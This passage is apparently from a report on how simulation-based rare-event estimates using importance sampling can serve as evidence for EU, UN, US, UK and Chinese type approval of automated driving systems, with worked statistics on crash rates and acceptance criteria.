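# Simulation-based rare-event estimates as evidence for type approval of automated driving systems

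## Type approval and the problem of counting rare crashes

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, including steering, braking, watching the road and deciding when to overtake. In the European Union and many countries outside it, a manufacturer may sell vehicles with such a system only after type approval, in which a public authority certifies that the vehicle type meets the rules. The authority needs reason to believe that the system will not hurt or kill people more often than human drivers do. But fatal crashes are so rare per hour of driving that test driving before approval cannot show how often an ADS will be involved in them.

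Simulation may make it practical to estimate how often rare crashes happen. Engineers can simulate traffic in which dangerous situations are common, count the crashes, and correct the count for the extra danger. This gives a rare-event estimate, which is an estimate of a very small probability that takes far fewer runs than plain counting. Whether an approval authority could rely on one depends on the sampling method, the simulator's models of traffic and the vehicle, and what the rules accept as evidence.

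### Approval before sale and self-certification

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's rules for the type approval of an ADS. A central term is the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the manufacturer designed the system. One ODD might be a few city districts in dry weather, another a motorway route between two depots. A crash rate means little without an ODD, since the same software could be safe in those city districts but dangerous on the motorway. Testers check the system against traffic situations they describe, called scenarios. In a cut-in, for example, another car moves into the lane just ahead, and testers can vary its speed, the gap it leaves and the time it takes to change lanes.

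The manufacturer submits a description of the ADS and its ODD, its acceptance criteria (the level of risk it commits not to exceed) and its evidence. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses these and can issue a certificate for the whole vehicle type.

The United States has no type approval for cars. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle complies with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may check. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that the test procedures in the standards apply to the agency's own compliance testing, and that manufacturers need not ensure that their vehicles can undergo them. The traditional standards also do not cover how an automated vehicle drives. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) repeat a point from earlier work at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, that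 a car could meet every federal standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". TTNews reports that NHTSA is now working on requirements for driving behaviour, with tests of "behavioral competencies".

Self-certification and national type approval have had a common technical basis since June 2026, when a UN forum adopted the first global rules for ADS. Under these rules, manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Countries can write the global technical regulation into domestic law under either system, as the vehicle-security vendor AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains, while a parallel instrument, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for type approvals that participating countries mutually recognise.

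A European authority has to decide on approval while the fleet is small or does not yet exist, whereas a US manufacturer can build up a record on public roads and answer for it later. The EU has eased this difficulty by admitting driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme, with a limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers, starting with automated valet parking.

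### Three kinds of evidence

Under the 2022 regulation, risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. This criterion concerns a rate, and manufacturers can submit three kinds of evidence that differ greatly in how relevant they are to it.

Passes in set scenarios are the most familiar kind of evidence. Under the EU's valet-parking rules, testers place the smallest object that the system has to detect behind a curve, in the centre of a parking space or just past the top of a ramp, and check that the car stops for it. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Such a test shows what the car does in that situation, but not how often the situation comes up or what the car does in situations that nobody put on the list. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility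 Benefits*, her testimony to a US congressional committee, Kalra (2017) made a comparison with the road test for a driving licence. She argued that an ADS could demonstrate basic skills by passing a road test, but that the test could not assess its safety performance.

Miles driven on real roads are direct evidence of the crash rate, because dangerous situations arise as often as they do in ordinary traffic. But some miles are less informative, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points to "low value" miles, which a developer could easily accumulate on empty roads. *Certified Control* (2021) raises the harder problem that any change to the code invalidates the statistical record, because the miles were driven with the old software.

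The third kind is an estimated crash rate from simulation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a testing programme that keeps such an estimate apart from scenario passes. Their Behavioral Competency Test records whether the vehicle crashes in each of a set of predefined cases. Their Driving Intelligence Test estimates

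crash rate = E[P(A | x)], with x drawn from P(x).

Here x describes one episode of driving, including where every vehicle starts and what the surrounding vehicles then do, and A is the event of a crash. The base distribution P(x) is the assumed real-world distribution of traffic. The crash rate is the chance that the ADS crashes in an episode, averaged over all kinds of episodes and weighted by how often each occurs.

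The Commission's research service makes a similar distinction in its guidance on the EU rules, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). The guidance separates evidence that the ADS meets explicit requirements from evidence that the remaining risk, in cases the requirements do not cover, stays below a threshold.

### How many hours without a death

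Suppose that crashes of a given kind occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then exp(−λT). If T hours pass without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on λ is the rate at which that probability equals 5%. Setting exp(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / T, or about 3/T.

The EU rules give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's rate is below that would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 34 years. Even 1,500 vehicles, the limit for a small series, would log only 13 million hours in a year of continuous driving.

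Limits on the rates of more common events are much easier to demonstrate. Showing that a rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile takes one million crash-free miles, which a hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would cover in under three weeks. That threshold is realistic, since it lies between the rates that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found for human drivers (4.06 crashes per million miles) and the robotaxi company Waymo (1.28), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026). But at 1.28 crashes per million miles, the chance of driving a million miles without a crash is exp(−1.28), or about 28%, so a fleet with less than a third of the human crash rate would fail the test more often than not.

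After a death, the test can continue, but it must run longer. One death raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/T, so the required 30 million hours become 47 million. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses Bayesian statistics to calculate how many more fatality-free miles a claim needs after a first death, combining the miles driven with prior confidence that the system meets its engineering goal. The result therefore depends partly on how much prior confidence an authority will accept.

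*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, is the classic statement of the problem. Its benchmarks are the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 vehicles, larger than any they knew of, driving 24 hours a day all year at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the driving has to show | Crashes (million miles) | Injuries (million miles) | Deaths (million miles) | Fleet time for deaths |
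|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs (95% confidence) | 1.6 | 3.9 | 275 | 12.5 years |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate (95% confidence) | 51 | 125 | 8,800 | 400 years |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate (95% confidence, 80% power) | 65 | 161 | 11,000 | 500 years |

The 3/T rule, with T in miles, gives the 275 million miles as 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The 80% power in the last row means that if a fleet really is 20% better, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the improvement is only 5%, the distance for deaths grows to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock regarded even these figures as optimistic, because they had treated the human rate as a known constant. That rate changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994), and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported.

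The assumption of a 100-vehicle fleet is the most outdated. The formula depends only on total miles, and Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 vehicles could cover the fatality-free distance in six weeks. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure of 275 million, and it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark. Road driving can now provide answers that were out of reach in 2016. But 275 million miles are sufficient evidence about deaths only if nobody dies in them and the system stays the same throughout. Waymo also gathered its miles largely by running a public service, and an authority assessing a new vehicle type has no such record to consult.

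### Why plain simulation meets the same obstacle

An obvious response is to simulate the driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* describes a virtual world in which the vehicle's software covers tens of billions of miles. Simulated driving injures nobody, and a developer can repeat all of it after a software change. However, crashes are as rare in a faithful simulation as they are on the road.

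In plain Monte Carlo simulation, engineers draw n independent episodes from the base distribution P, run the ADS through each one and count the crashes, K. Their estimate of the crash probability p is K/n. Since each run either ends in a crash or does not, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is about

1/√(np).

The product np is the expected number of crashes, so relative precision depends only on that number. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 expected crashes, or 10⁸ runs if p is 10⁻⁶ per run. The same reasoning applies to Kalra and Paddock's second question, where estimating the fatality rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires observing 96 deaths.

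A hundred million runs may be feasible. If each covers 30 seconds of traffic and the simulator runs in real time, they take about 95 years of computing, or five weeks on a thousand processors. An authority that needs only an upper bound could get one sooner, because 3 million runs without a crash put p below 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. Estimating a death rate takes much longer: at 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a hundred deaths take a billion simulated hours, or more than a century on the same thousand processors. Liu and colleagues call brute-force mileage impractical "even in simulations". Almost all the computing in a brute-force simulation would go into uneventful driving. Importance sampling can avoid this waste by deliberately drawing dangerous episodes and then weighting the results to compensate.

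### Sampling error and model error

The uncertainty in these calculations is sampling error, which exists because the number of runs or miles is finite. More runs reduce it, and a confidence interval measures it. A simulated estimate has a second error as well. Let p_sim be the crash probability inside the simulator, the value that the estimate would approach if the runs went on for ever, and p_real the probability on the road. Then

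estimate − p_real = (estimate − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real).

The first bracket is sampling error. The second is model error, which more runs do not reduce. It can come from a base distribution with too few aggressive drivers, or from a simulated camera that performs better in low sun than the real one. Ciuffo and colleagues expect simulation to give valid estimates of collisions and their severity with a fraction of the effort of road testing, but only if the description of the scenarios and of the system's performance limitations is accurate and sufficiently complete. Road testing largely avoids model error because its episodes come from real traffic, but the roads, weather and software must match those the certificate will cover.

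More simulation runs reduce sampling error but do not correct a wrong base distribution. Suppose that every crash of some ADS follows a very close cut-in, and that drivers in its ODD make such cut-ins three times as often as the base distribution assumes. If the simulator's crash probability is 10⁻⁶ per episode, the real one is 3 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers would typically report a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ after 10⁸ plain runs, and about 0.98 to 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ after 10¹⁰. Both intervals are far below the real value. A more efficient sampling method would produce the narrower interval sooner, but would not bring it closer to the real value.

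## What approval rules accept as evidence

A manufacturer can include a simulated crash rate in an application for EU type approval, but it cannot obtain approval on that evidence alone. The law in force is the 2022 regulation as amended in March 2026. A UN regulation that would apply in more countries was in its objection period in early December 2026.

### The comparison with human driving

The European Commission's definition of unreasonable risk requires the authority to compare the rate for the ADS with the rate for manual driving in the same kind of service. For a driverless shuttle in a city centre, the authority would use the rate for buses on similar routes, since the rate for private cars on motorways would be of little use.

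The definition does not specify which human drivers to use for comparison. Ordinary crash statistics average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or speeding. But when manufacturers set their acceptance criteria under Annex II, they must also take account of any available data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", whose drivers presumably crash less. Two manufacturers could therefore choose quite different benchmarks and both cite the regulation in support.

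Annex III requires the assessment to show no increase in risk, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This largely prevents a manufacturer from offsetting more crashes of one kind with fewer of another. Suppose human driving in some ODD leads to ten deaths per 100 million hours, six in collisions between cars and four among pedestrians crossing the road. An ADS that reduced the deaths in car collisions to one but raised those among pedestrians to six would pass the overall comparison, with seven deaths in total, and fail the one for pedestrians.

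Comparing scenario by scenario makes rare deaths even harder to count on the road. If a manufacturer divides a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour evenly among 20 scenarios, each gets 5 × 10⁻⁹. By the 3/T rule, showing that one scenario stays below its share would take 600 million hours of driving without a death of that kind. A rare-event estimate would be especially useful here because engineers can simulate one scenario at a time. The human benchmark may then be harder to obtain than the ADS rate, since someone has to work out from accident records how many people die per hour of comparable human driving in, say, cut-ins.

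### The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

Under the regulation, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria. The indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ appears only in a footnote to Annex II, as one that "could be considered" when an ADS enters the market. The Commission derived it from combined EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar services. The JRC, the Commission's research service, covers safety targets and acceptance criteria in an appendix to its guidance on the regulation.

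The figure is therefore closer to an example than to a legal limit. If human drivers in a service have a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, an authority would have no obvious ground to refuse an ADS just because its rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷. In a service where the human rate is 0.2 × 10⁻⁷, an ADS rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ would be a poor result.

A per-hour criterion also allows slow vehicles more deaths per kilometre than fast ones. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a shuttle averaging 20 km/h would be involved in 5 deaths per billion kilometres, and a truck averaging 80 km/h in 1.25. The 2013 US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at their assumed average of 25 miles per hour. An ADS that met the EU figure at that speed would have well under half that rate.

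Annex II also specifies no confidence level. Suppose a manufacturer estimates a rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The central estimate meets the indicative criterion, but the upper bound exceeds it. The manufacturer and the authority would have to agree which of the two must meet the criterion, preferably before anyone runs the simulation.

### Where an estimate goes in an EU application

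The application includes an information document, which follows a template in Annex I of the regulation. The template has entries for the acceptance criteria, the selection of scenarios, the methods and tools, and the results, and separate entries for the uncertainty of the results and their interpretation. A rare-event estimate would fit easily into this template. Its confidence interval belongs under uncertainty, but that entry is not limited to sampling error, so an authority could reasonably object if a manufacturer gave only the interval and left out what it knew about model error.

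The manufacturer can keep the detailed analysis confidential but must open it to inspection, for instance at its engineering site. For a rare-event estimate, the analysis would presumably include the base distribution and the record of how the engineers oversampled dangerous cases. The authority then makes spot checks to establish that the safety argument is understandable and logical, that the validation plans are robust enough, and that the manufacturer has completed them. Spot checks seem better suited to a design document than to a statistical estimate, because one wrong assumption about cut-ins can change the estimate threefold while the argument remains just as logical.

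The estimate could support the overall comparison with manual driving and the comparisons for individual scenarios. No authority can test every combination of speed, weather and traffic in an operational design domain, and the manufacturer must demonstrate that the vehicle remains under safe control in the untested ones. The estimate could also help with that demonstration. The Commission specifically allows simulation for scenarios that are hard to stage on a test track or in real traffic, provided that the manufacturer validates the toolchain, including by comparing its output with physical tests.

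### The limits on simulation

Under Annex III, an authority may not base type approval solely on computer simulations, and simulation may not replace the physical tests in Part 3 of the annex. Even a manufacturer with an excellent simulator must therefore put a vehicle through every Part 3 test relevant to the vehicle's ODD.

The authority must conduct or witness these tests. On a track, the vehicle has to keep its lane for at least five minutes, including behind a lead vehicle that swerves. It has to avoid a pedestrian target crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist target crossing at 15 km/h, and stop behind a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. It must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. On the road, it has to handle junctions, roundabouts and roadworks where these are part of the ODD. The authority chooses the combinations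 of speed, road curvature and other parameters, and can add scenarios.

The requirement for cut-ins illustrates how passing a test differs from having a low crash rate. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The ADS must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle enters its lane, the TTC is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the closing speed and β the braking deceleration, which the Commission sets at 6 m/s² for most vehicles. The ADS has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking, and the brakes take τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

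Below the threshold, the ADS may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity, if the manufacturer can show that this is safer. A vehicle could therefore meet the requirement in every test and still crash often, if drivers in its ODD regularly cut in with 1.2 seconds to spare. Those crashes count in full towards overall risk. The authority tests some cut-ins too close for any ADS to avoid a collision, but a rare-event estimate can also weight them by their frequency, as long as the base distribution is right.

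### Small series and valet parking

The regulation covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. Until 2026, driverless vehicles of all these kinds could enter the market only through the small-series scheme, which exempts them from some other type-approval rules. The scheme limits the number of registrations, which caps the harm a wrong estimate can do. If 1,500 vehicles ran day and night for a year at exactly 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 1.3 people would die.

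The European Commission's amendment of 3 March 2026 lifted the small-series limit first for valet parking. The Commission's reasons were that solutions for large-scale use were already available and that new UN rules on steering and braking allowed these vehicles to comply with ordinary whole-vehicle approval. The amendment also added Annex V, which sets a maximum speed of 30 km/h and a separate set of tests, on top of the existing requirements. The small-series limit still applies to the other uses.

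Annex V replaces the TTC threshold with a requirement that the parking system avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or stand in its path in the direction of driving. If this is taken literally, no rare-event estimate can demonstrate compliance, since any collision probability above zero allows for collisions that the rule forbids. The manufacturer could still use an estimate for the comparison with human drivers that Annex II still requires.

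That comparison becomes more important once there is no limit on the number of vehicles. A million cars that each spend five minutes a day parking themselves would log about 30 million hours a year, and at 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour about three people a year would die. The indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ comes from vehicles on ordinary roads, so it looks lax for a system that never exceeds 30 km/h.

### The UN rules and their legal status

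The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted on both global texts, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. R185 falls under a 1958 agreement, and GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement to which the United States is a party.

After the June vote, R185 still has to pass an objection period. As depositary of the 1958 agreement, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, by about 30 January 2027. If adopted, R185 enters into force the same day for all parties except those that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date. Until then, no authority can issue an approval under R185.

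GTR 26 follows a different procedure. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), WP.29 establishes a global technical regulation by vote, but the vote alone creates no duty for manufacturers. Each party to the 1998 agreement should then start to incorporate all or part of the regulation into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot.

R185 very probably contains no numerical risk target. The central requirement in the January draft of the GTR was that an ADS perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected that the draft did not define this baseline, specify how to demonstrate equivalence, or give a clear benchmark for how much validation is sufficient. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, lists the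 final changes to R185 in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). They concern numbering, fallback requirements and data recording, and none sets a risk target. The site also reproduces the account that Japan's co-chair of the drafting group gave to WP.29 in March, in which he explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

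After the June vote, UN News similarly described the standard as performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. This benchmark is probably stricter than the EU's, which is a manually driven vehicle, but it is harder to express as a rate because police and insurers record crashes by all drivers and nobody keeps separate statistics for careful ones.

### The safety case as a legal requirement

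A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free of unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley calls it the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The nearest equivalent in the EU regulation is the manufacturer's "safety concept" and its supporting documents. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must produce a safety case, and the authority can assess whether its evidence supports its claims.

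A rare-event estimate would be one piece of evidence in such a case. The top claim might be that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk in its ODD, supported by a second claim that it crashes less often than a competent and careful driver in situations outside the set tests. The estimate supports the second claim only if the base distribution matches traffic in the ODD and the simulated vehicle behaves like the real one, and each of these further claims needs its own evidence. The format is useful because an authority can accept the calculation but reject the conclusion, and can say which claim failed.

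A simulation-based estimate would not be enough on its own under this proposal either. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world testing, run a safety management system, and monitor their vehicles after sale. Sidley notes that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests.

The January draft also required that the driving behaviour of an ADS "shall not cause collisions", which is hard to assess with a crash rate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called this requirement unachievable because sensors can lose their view, other road users are unpredictable and a car needs distance to stop. It proposed a standard of unreasonable risk instead. To use an estimated crash rate as evidence for the draft requirement, engineers would have to separate the crashes that the ADS causes from those it is involved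 in but does not cause. The draft described analysing causation as complex.

### Guidance on the careful driver

A guidance and interpretation document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply both UN texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the May 2026 draft, it explains the requirements without adding obligations. It was on WP.29's agenda as an informal document in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 for its possible adoption. It had no official standing in early December.

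In May 2026, the United Kingdom suggested how a manufacturer could show that an ADS reaches the level of a competent and careful driver (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies this level, and could compare the ADS with a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. A later proposal (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*) adds that no approach is presumed to be better, that manufacturers may combine several, and that they need to select and interpret data on human drivers with care.

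The reference-driver approach would suit a rare-event estimate. Engineers could put a model of a careful driver through the same simulated episodes as the ADS and compare the two crash rates. Some model error would then cancel. If the base distribution has too few close cut-ins, and close cut-ins cause every crash of both the ADS and the reference driver, both simulated rates are too low by the same factor and their ratio is still correct. Errors that affect only one of the two do not cancel. For example, an overly optimistic camera model would lower the ADS's estimated crash rate but not the reference driver's.

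### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so there is no federal approval application in which to submit an estimate. Manufacturers could include one in a safety case, but it would not replace certification to the federal standards. GTR 26 could change this only through new US rules, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation expects difficulties. By law, federal standards must be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a vehicle complies. The Alliance supported the GTR's adoption, but for this reason it prefers scenario-based metrics to a comparison with a careful driver. A crash estimate could perhaps become objective enough if every manufacturer used the same simulator, base distribution and number of runs, but someone would first have to standardise them.

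NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on ADS. It published a notice on 31 July 2026 and is taking comments for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists the possible chapters, which include one on the safety case and one on verification and validation with advanced testing methods. Advice on rare-event estimates would fit in either, but manufacturers would not have to follow it.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A simulation-based estimate could serve as evidence of this, but this human benchmark raises the same difficulty as the one in the UN rules. The Act also calls for an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions. A crash rate is weak evidence of that, since most infractions do not end in a crash.

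According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a WP.29 working party in January 2026 that the national regulation China is writing builds on the UN's draft GTR and adds further, more detailed provisions. A rare-event estimate could support the safety case if China keeps that element of the UN approach. If the added provisions include set tests, as in the EU, an estimate is unlikely to replace them.

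### Could simulation replace physical tests?

WP.29 is considering whether to allow virtual testing as an optional alternative to physical tests in its regulations more generally. At a recent workshop, participants discussed a proposal from the United Kingdom and the European Commission, modelled on R185, and another from the international carmakers' association OICA. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they have not yet agreed on what qualifications authorities and technical services would need, how to define levels of credibility, or how to deal with uncertainties and safety margins. They proposed another workshop in January.

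A safety margin would be important for rare-event estimates. If an authority believed that a simulator could be wrong by a factor of three, it could require an estimate below a third of the acceptance criterion. That factor would need supporting evidence, which more simulation runs could not provide. Even if WP.29 agrees on such a scheme, manufacturers in the EU would still have to pass the physical tests in Part 3 unless the Commission amended its regulation.

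## How importance sampling estimates a crash probability

Importance sampling corrects for oversampling dangerous situations by counting each simulated crash as a fraction of a crash. If a certain kind of close cut-in comes up 1,000 times as often in the simulation as in real traffic, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of runs.

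### The estimator

Let x describe one simulated episode, as before, and let 1(crash) be 1 if the ADS crashes in that episode and 0 if it does not. The target is

p = E_P[1(crash)],

the average of 1(crash) when episodes come from the base distribution P. Engineers draw the episodes x₁, …, xₙ from a different distribution q, the proposal distribution, which they choose so that crashes are common. They then calculate

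p̂ = (1/n) Σ 1(crash in xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/q(x).

The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio. The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment is exactly p. The proof takes two lines:

E_q[1(crash) w(x)] = ∫ 1(crash) [P(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

= ∫ 1(crash) P(x) dx = p.

Because q cancels, the estimate is correct on average for any q that satisfies the support condition: q(x) must be above zero wherever P(x) is above zero and the ADS crashes. The proposal may therefore leave out harmless episodes. If it leaves out some of the crashes, the estimate converges to p minus the probability of those crashes, and the logged weights do not show this error.

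### The variance and the ideal proposal

Unbiasedness is a weak guarantee, because a single experiment can still land far from p. How far depends on the variance. The runs are independent, so

Var(p̂) = (1/n) (E_q[1(crash) w²] − p²) = (1/n) (E_P[1(crash) w] − p²).

The second form follows because one factor of q cancels. If q equals P, every weight is 1 and the variance is p(1−p)/n, the same as for plain simulation. To lower the variance, engineers need a q that gives small weights to the crashes that would happen in real traffic.

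The variance is zero if every run contributes the same number. For that, q must draw nothing but crashes, and draw them in proportion to P:

q*(x) = 1(crash) P(x)/p.

The proposal q* is P conditioned on a crash, the distribution someone would get by recording real traffic for a very long time and keeping only the episodes in which the ADS crashed. Under q*, every weight P(x)/q*(x) equals p, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can use q* directly, because writing it down requires knowing p. It is still a useful guide, because it implies that a good proposal produces crashes like those most likely to happen on the road, which are seldom the most violent ones.

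*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that the number of runs needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from q*. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) made this threshold exact by showing that, for the estimate to approach p in relative terms, n must become large compared with w(x)/p, where x is a crash drawn at random from real traffic. In plain simulation that ratio is 1/p, so estimating the probability of a rare crash takes many runs.

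### A crash when X exceeds 5

Suppose one number X measures how hazardous an episode is. In real traffic X follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the ADS crashes whenever X is above 5. The crash probability is then p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Plain simulation needs about 100/p runs, or 3.5 × 10⁸, to estimate p with a relative standard error of 10%.

Now let the engineers draw X from a normal distribution centred on 5, with the same standard deviation. About half of the runs crash. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves at x:

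w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x−5)²/2) = exp(12.5 − 5x).

Suppose the first five draws are 4.1, 4.7, 5.2, 5.7 and 6.4. The first two do not produce a crash, so they contribute zero. The other three do, and their weights are 1.37 × 10⁻⁶, 1.13 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by five, or 2.97 × 10⁻⁷, which is within 4% of the true value. It is this close by luck, because the relative standard error with five runs is above 100%.

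The variance formula gives the number of runs that makes luck unnecessary. Completing the square in the exponent yields

E_P[1(X > 5) w] = e²⁵ × P(X > 10) = 5.49 × 10⁻¹³,

which is 6.68 p². The relative variance of one run is therefore 6.68 − 1 = 5.68, and a relative standard error of 10% takes 5.68/0.1², or about 570 runs. This is about 600,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs.

The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. *Variance Reduction Methods II* (Haugh, 2004) uses a threshold of 20 instead of 5. A standard normal draw exceeds 20 about once in 3.6 × 10⁸⁸ tries, but with a proposal centred on 20, it still takes only about 2,400 runs to reach an error of 10%.

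These savings depend heavily on the choice of q, as other proposals for the threshold of 5 show:

| Proposal distribution | Share of runs that crash | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal centred on 0 (plain simulation) | 0.00003% | 350 million |
| Normal centred on 5 | 50% | 570 |
| Normal centred on 8 | 99.9% | 46,000 |
| Normal centred on 5, standard deviation 0.5 | 50% | No number suffices |
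| 5 plus an exponential variable with mean 0.2 | 100% | 1 |

A high crash count in the simulator is poor evidence of a good estimate. The proposal centred on 8 produces the second-highest share of crashes but is 80 times less efficient than the one centred on 5. Most real crashes would have X only just above 5, and the proposal centred on 8 seldom draws such values. When it does, the weight is up to 1,200 times p, so the estimate jumps.

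The narrow proposal, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gives an estimate with infinite variance. Its density falls off so much faster than P that the weights grow without limit for large x. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns against such "light tailed" proposals. The proposal in the last row of the table, taken from one of Owen's exercises, is nearly ideal. Every draw is a crash, the weights are almost equal, and a single run has a relative standard error of about 7%. Choosing such a proposal requires knowing exactly where crashes begin. Nobody knows this for real driving software, so engineers usually use an algorithm to search for q.

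### Cut-ins

In a cut-in, two numbers replace X: the gap when the other car starts to move over, and the speed difference. Liu and colleagues fitted a joint distribution of these numbers to 11,701 recorded cut-ins, and in their test the two numbers fully determine a test case. They also give the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed.

In *Accelerated testing for automated vehicles safety evaluation in cut-in scenarios*, Xu, Zou and Sun (2018) extracted 32,104 cut-ins from recordings of ordinary driving in Shanghai and fitted an exponential distribution with mean 0.0647 per second to the reciprocal of the time to collision. The reciprocal is convenient because it is largest in the most dangerous cases. Suppose an ADS crashes whenever the time to collision is below one second. Under the fitted distribution, its crash probability per cut-in is exp(−1/0.0647), or 1.9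 × 10⁻⁷, close to the value in the X > 5 example.

If engineers raise the mean of the reciprocal from 0.0647 to 1 and leave the distribution of gaps unchanged, 37% of simulated cut-ins end in a crash. A cut-in at exactly one second has a weight of 8.1 × 10⁻⁶, and one at 0.9 seconds has a weight of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Reaching an error of 10% takes about 2,100 runs instead of 520 million. The fitted curve is the weak point, because 32,104 recorded cut-ins provide very little evidence about an event that happens twice in ten million cut-ins.

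Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, believed they were the first to test automated vehicles using importance sampling with an automatic search for q. They took 403,581 lane changes from a field study in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. The vehicle under test was a simple computer model with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. When they estimated how often it came too close to the other car, which they called a conflict, the search shifted the distribution of gaps and barely changed that of time to collision. When they estimated how often it crashed, the search did the reverse, because the model's emergency brake responds to time to collision.

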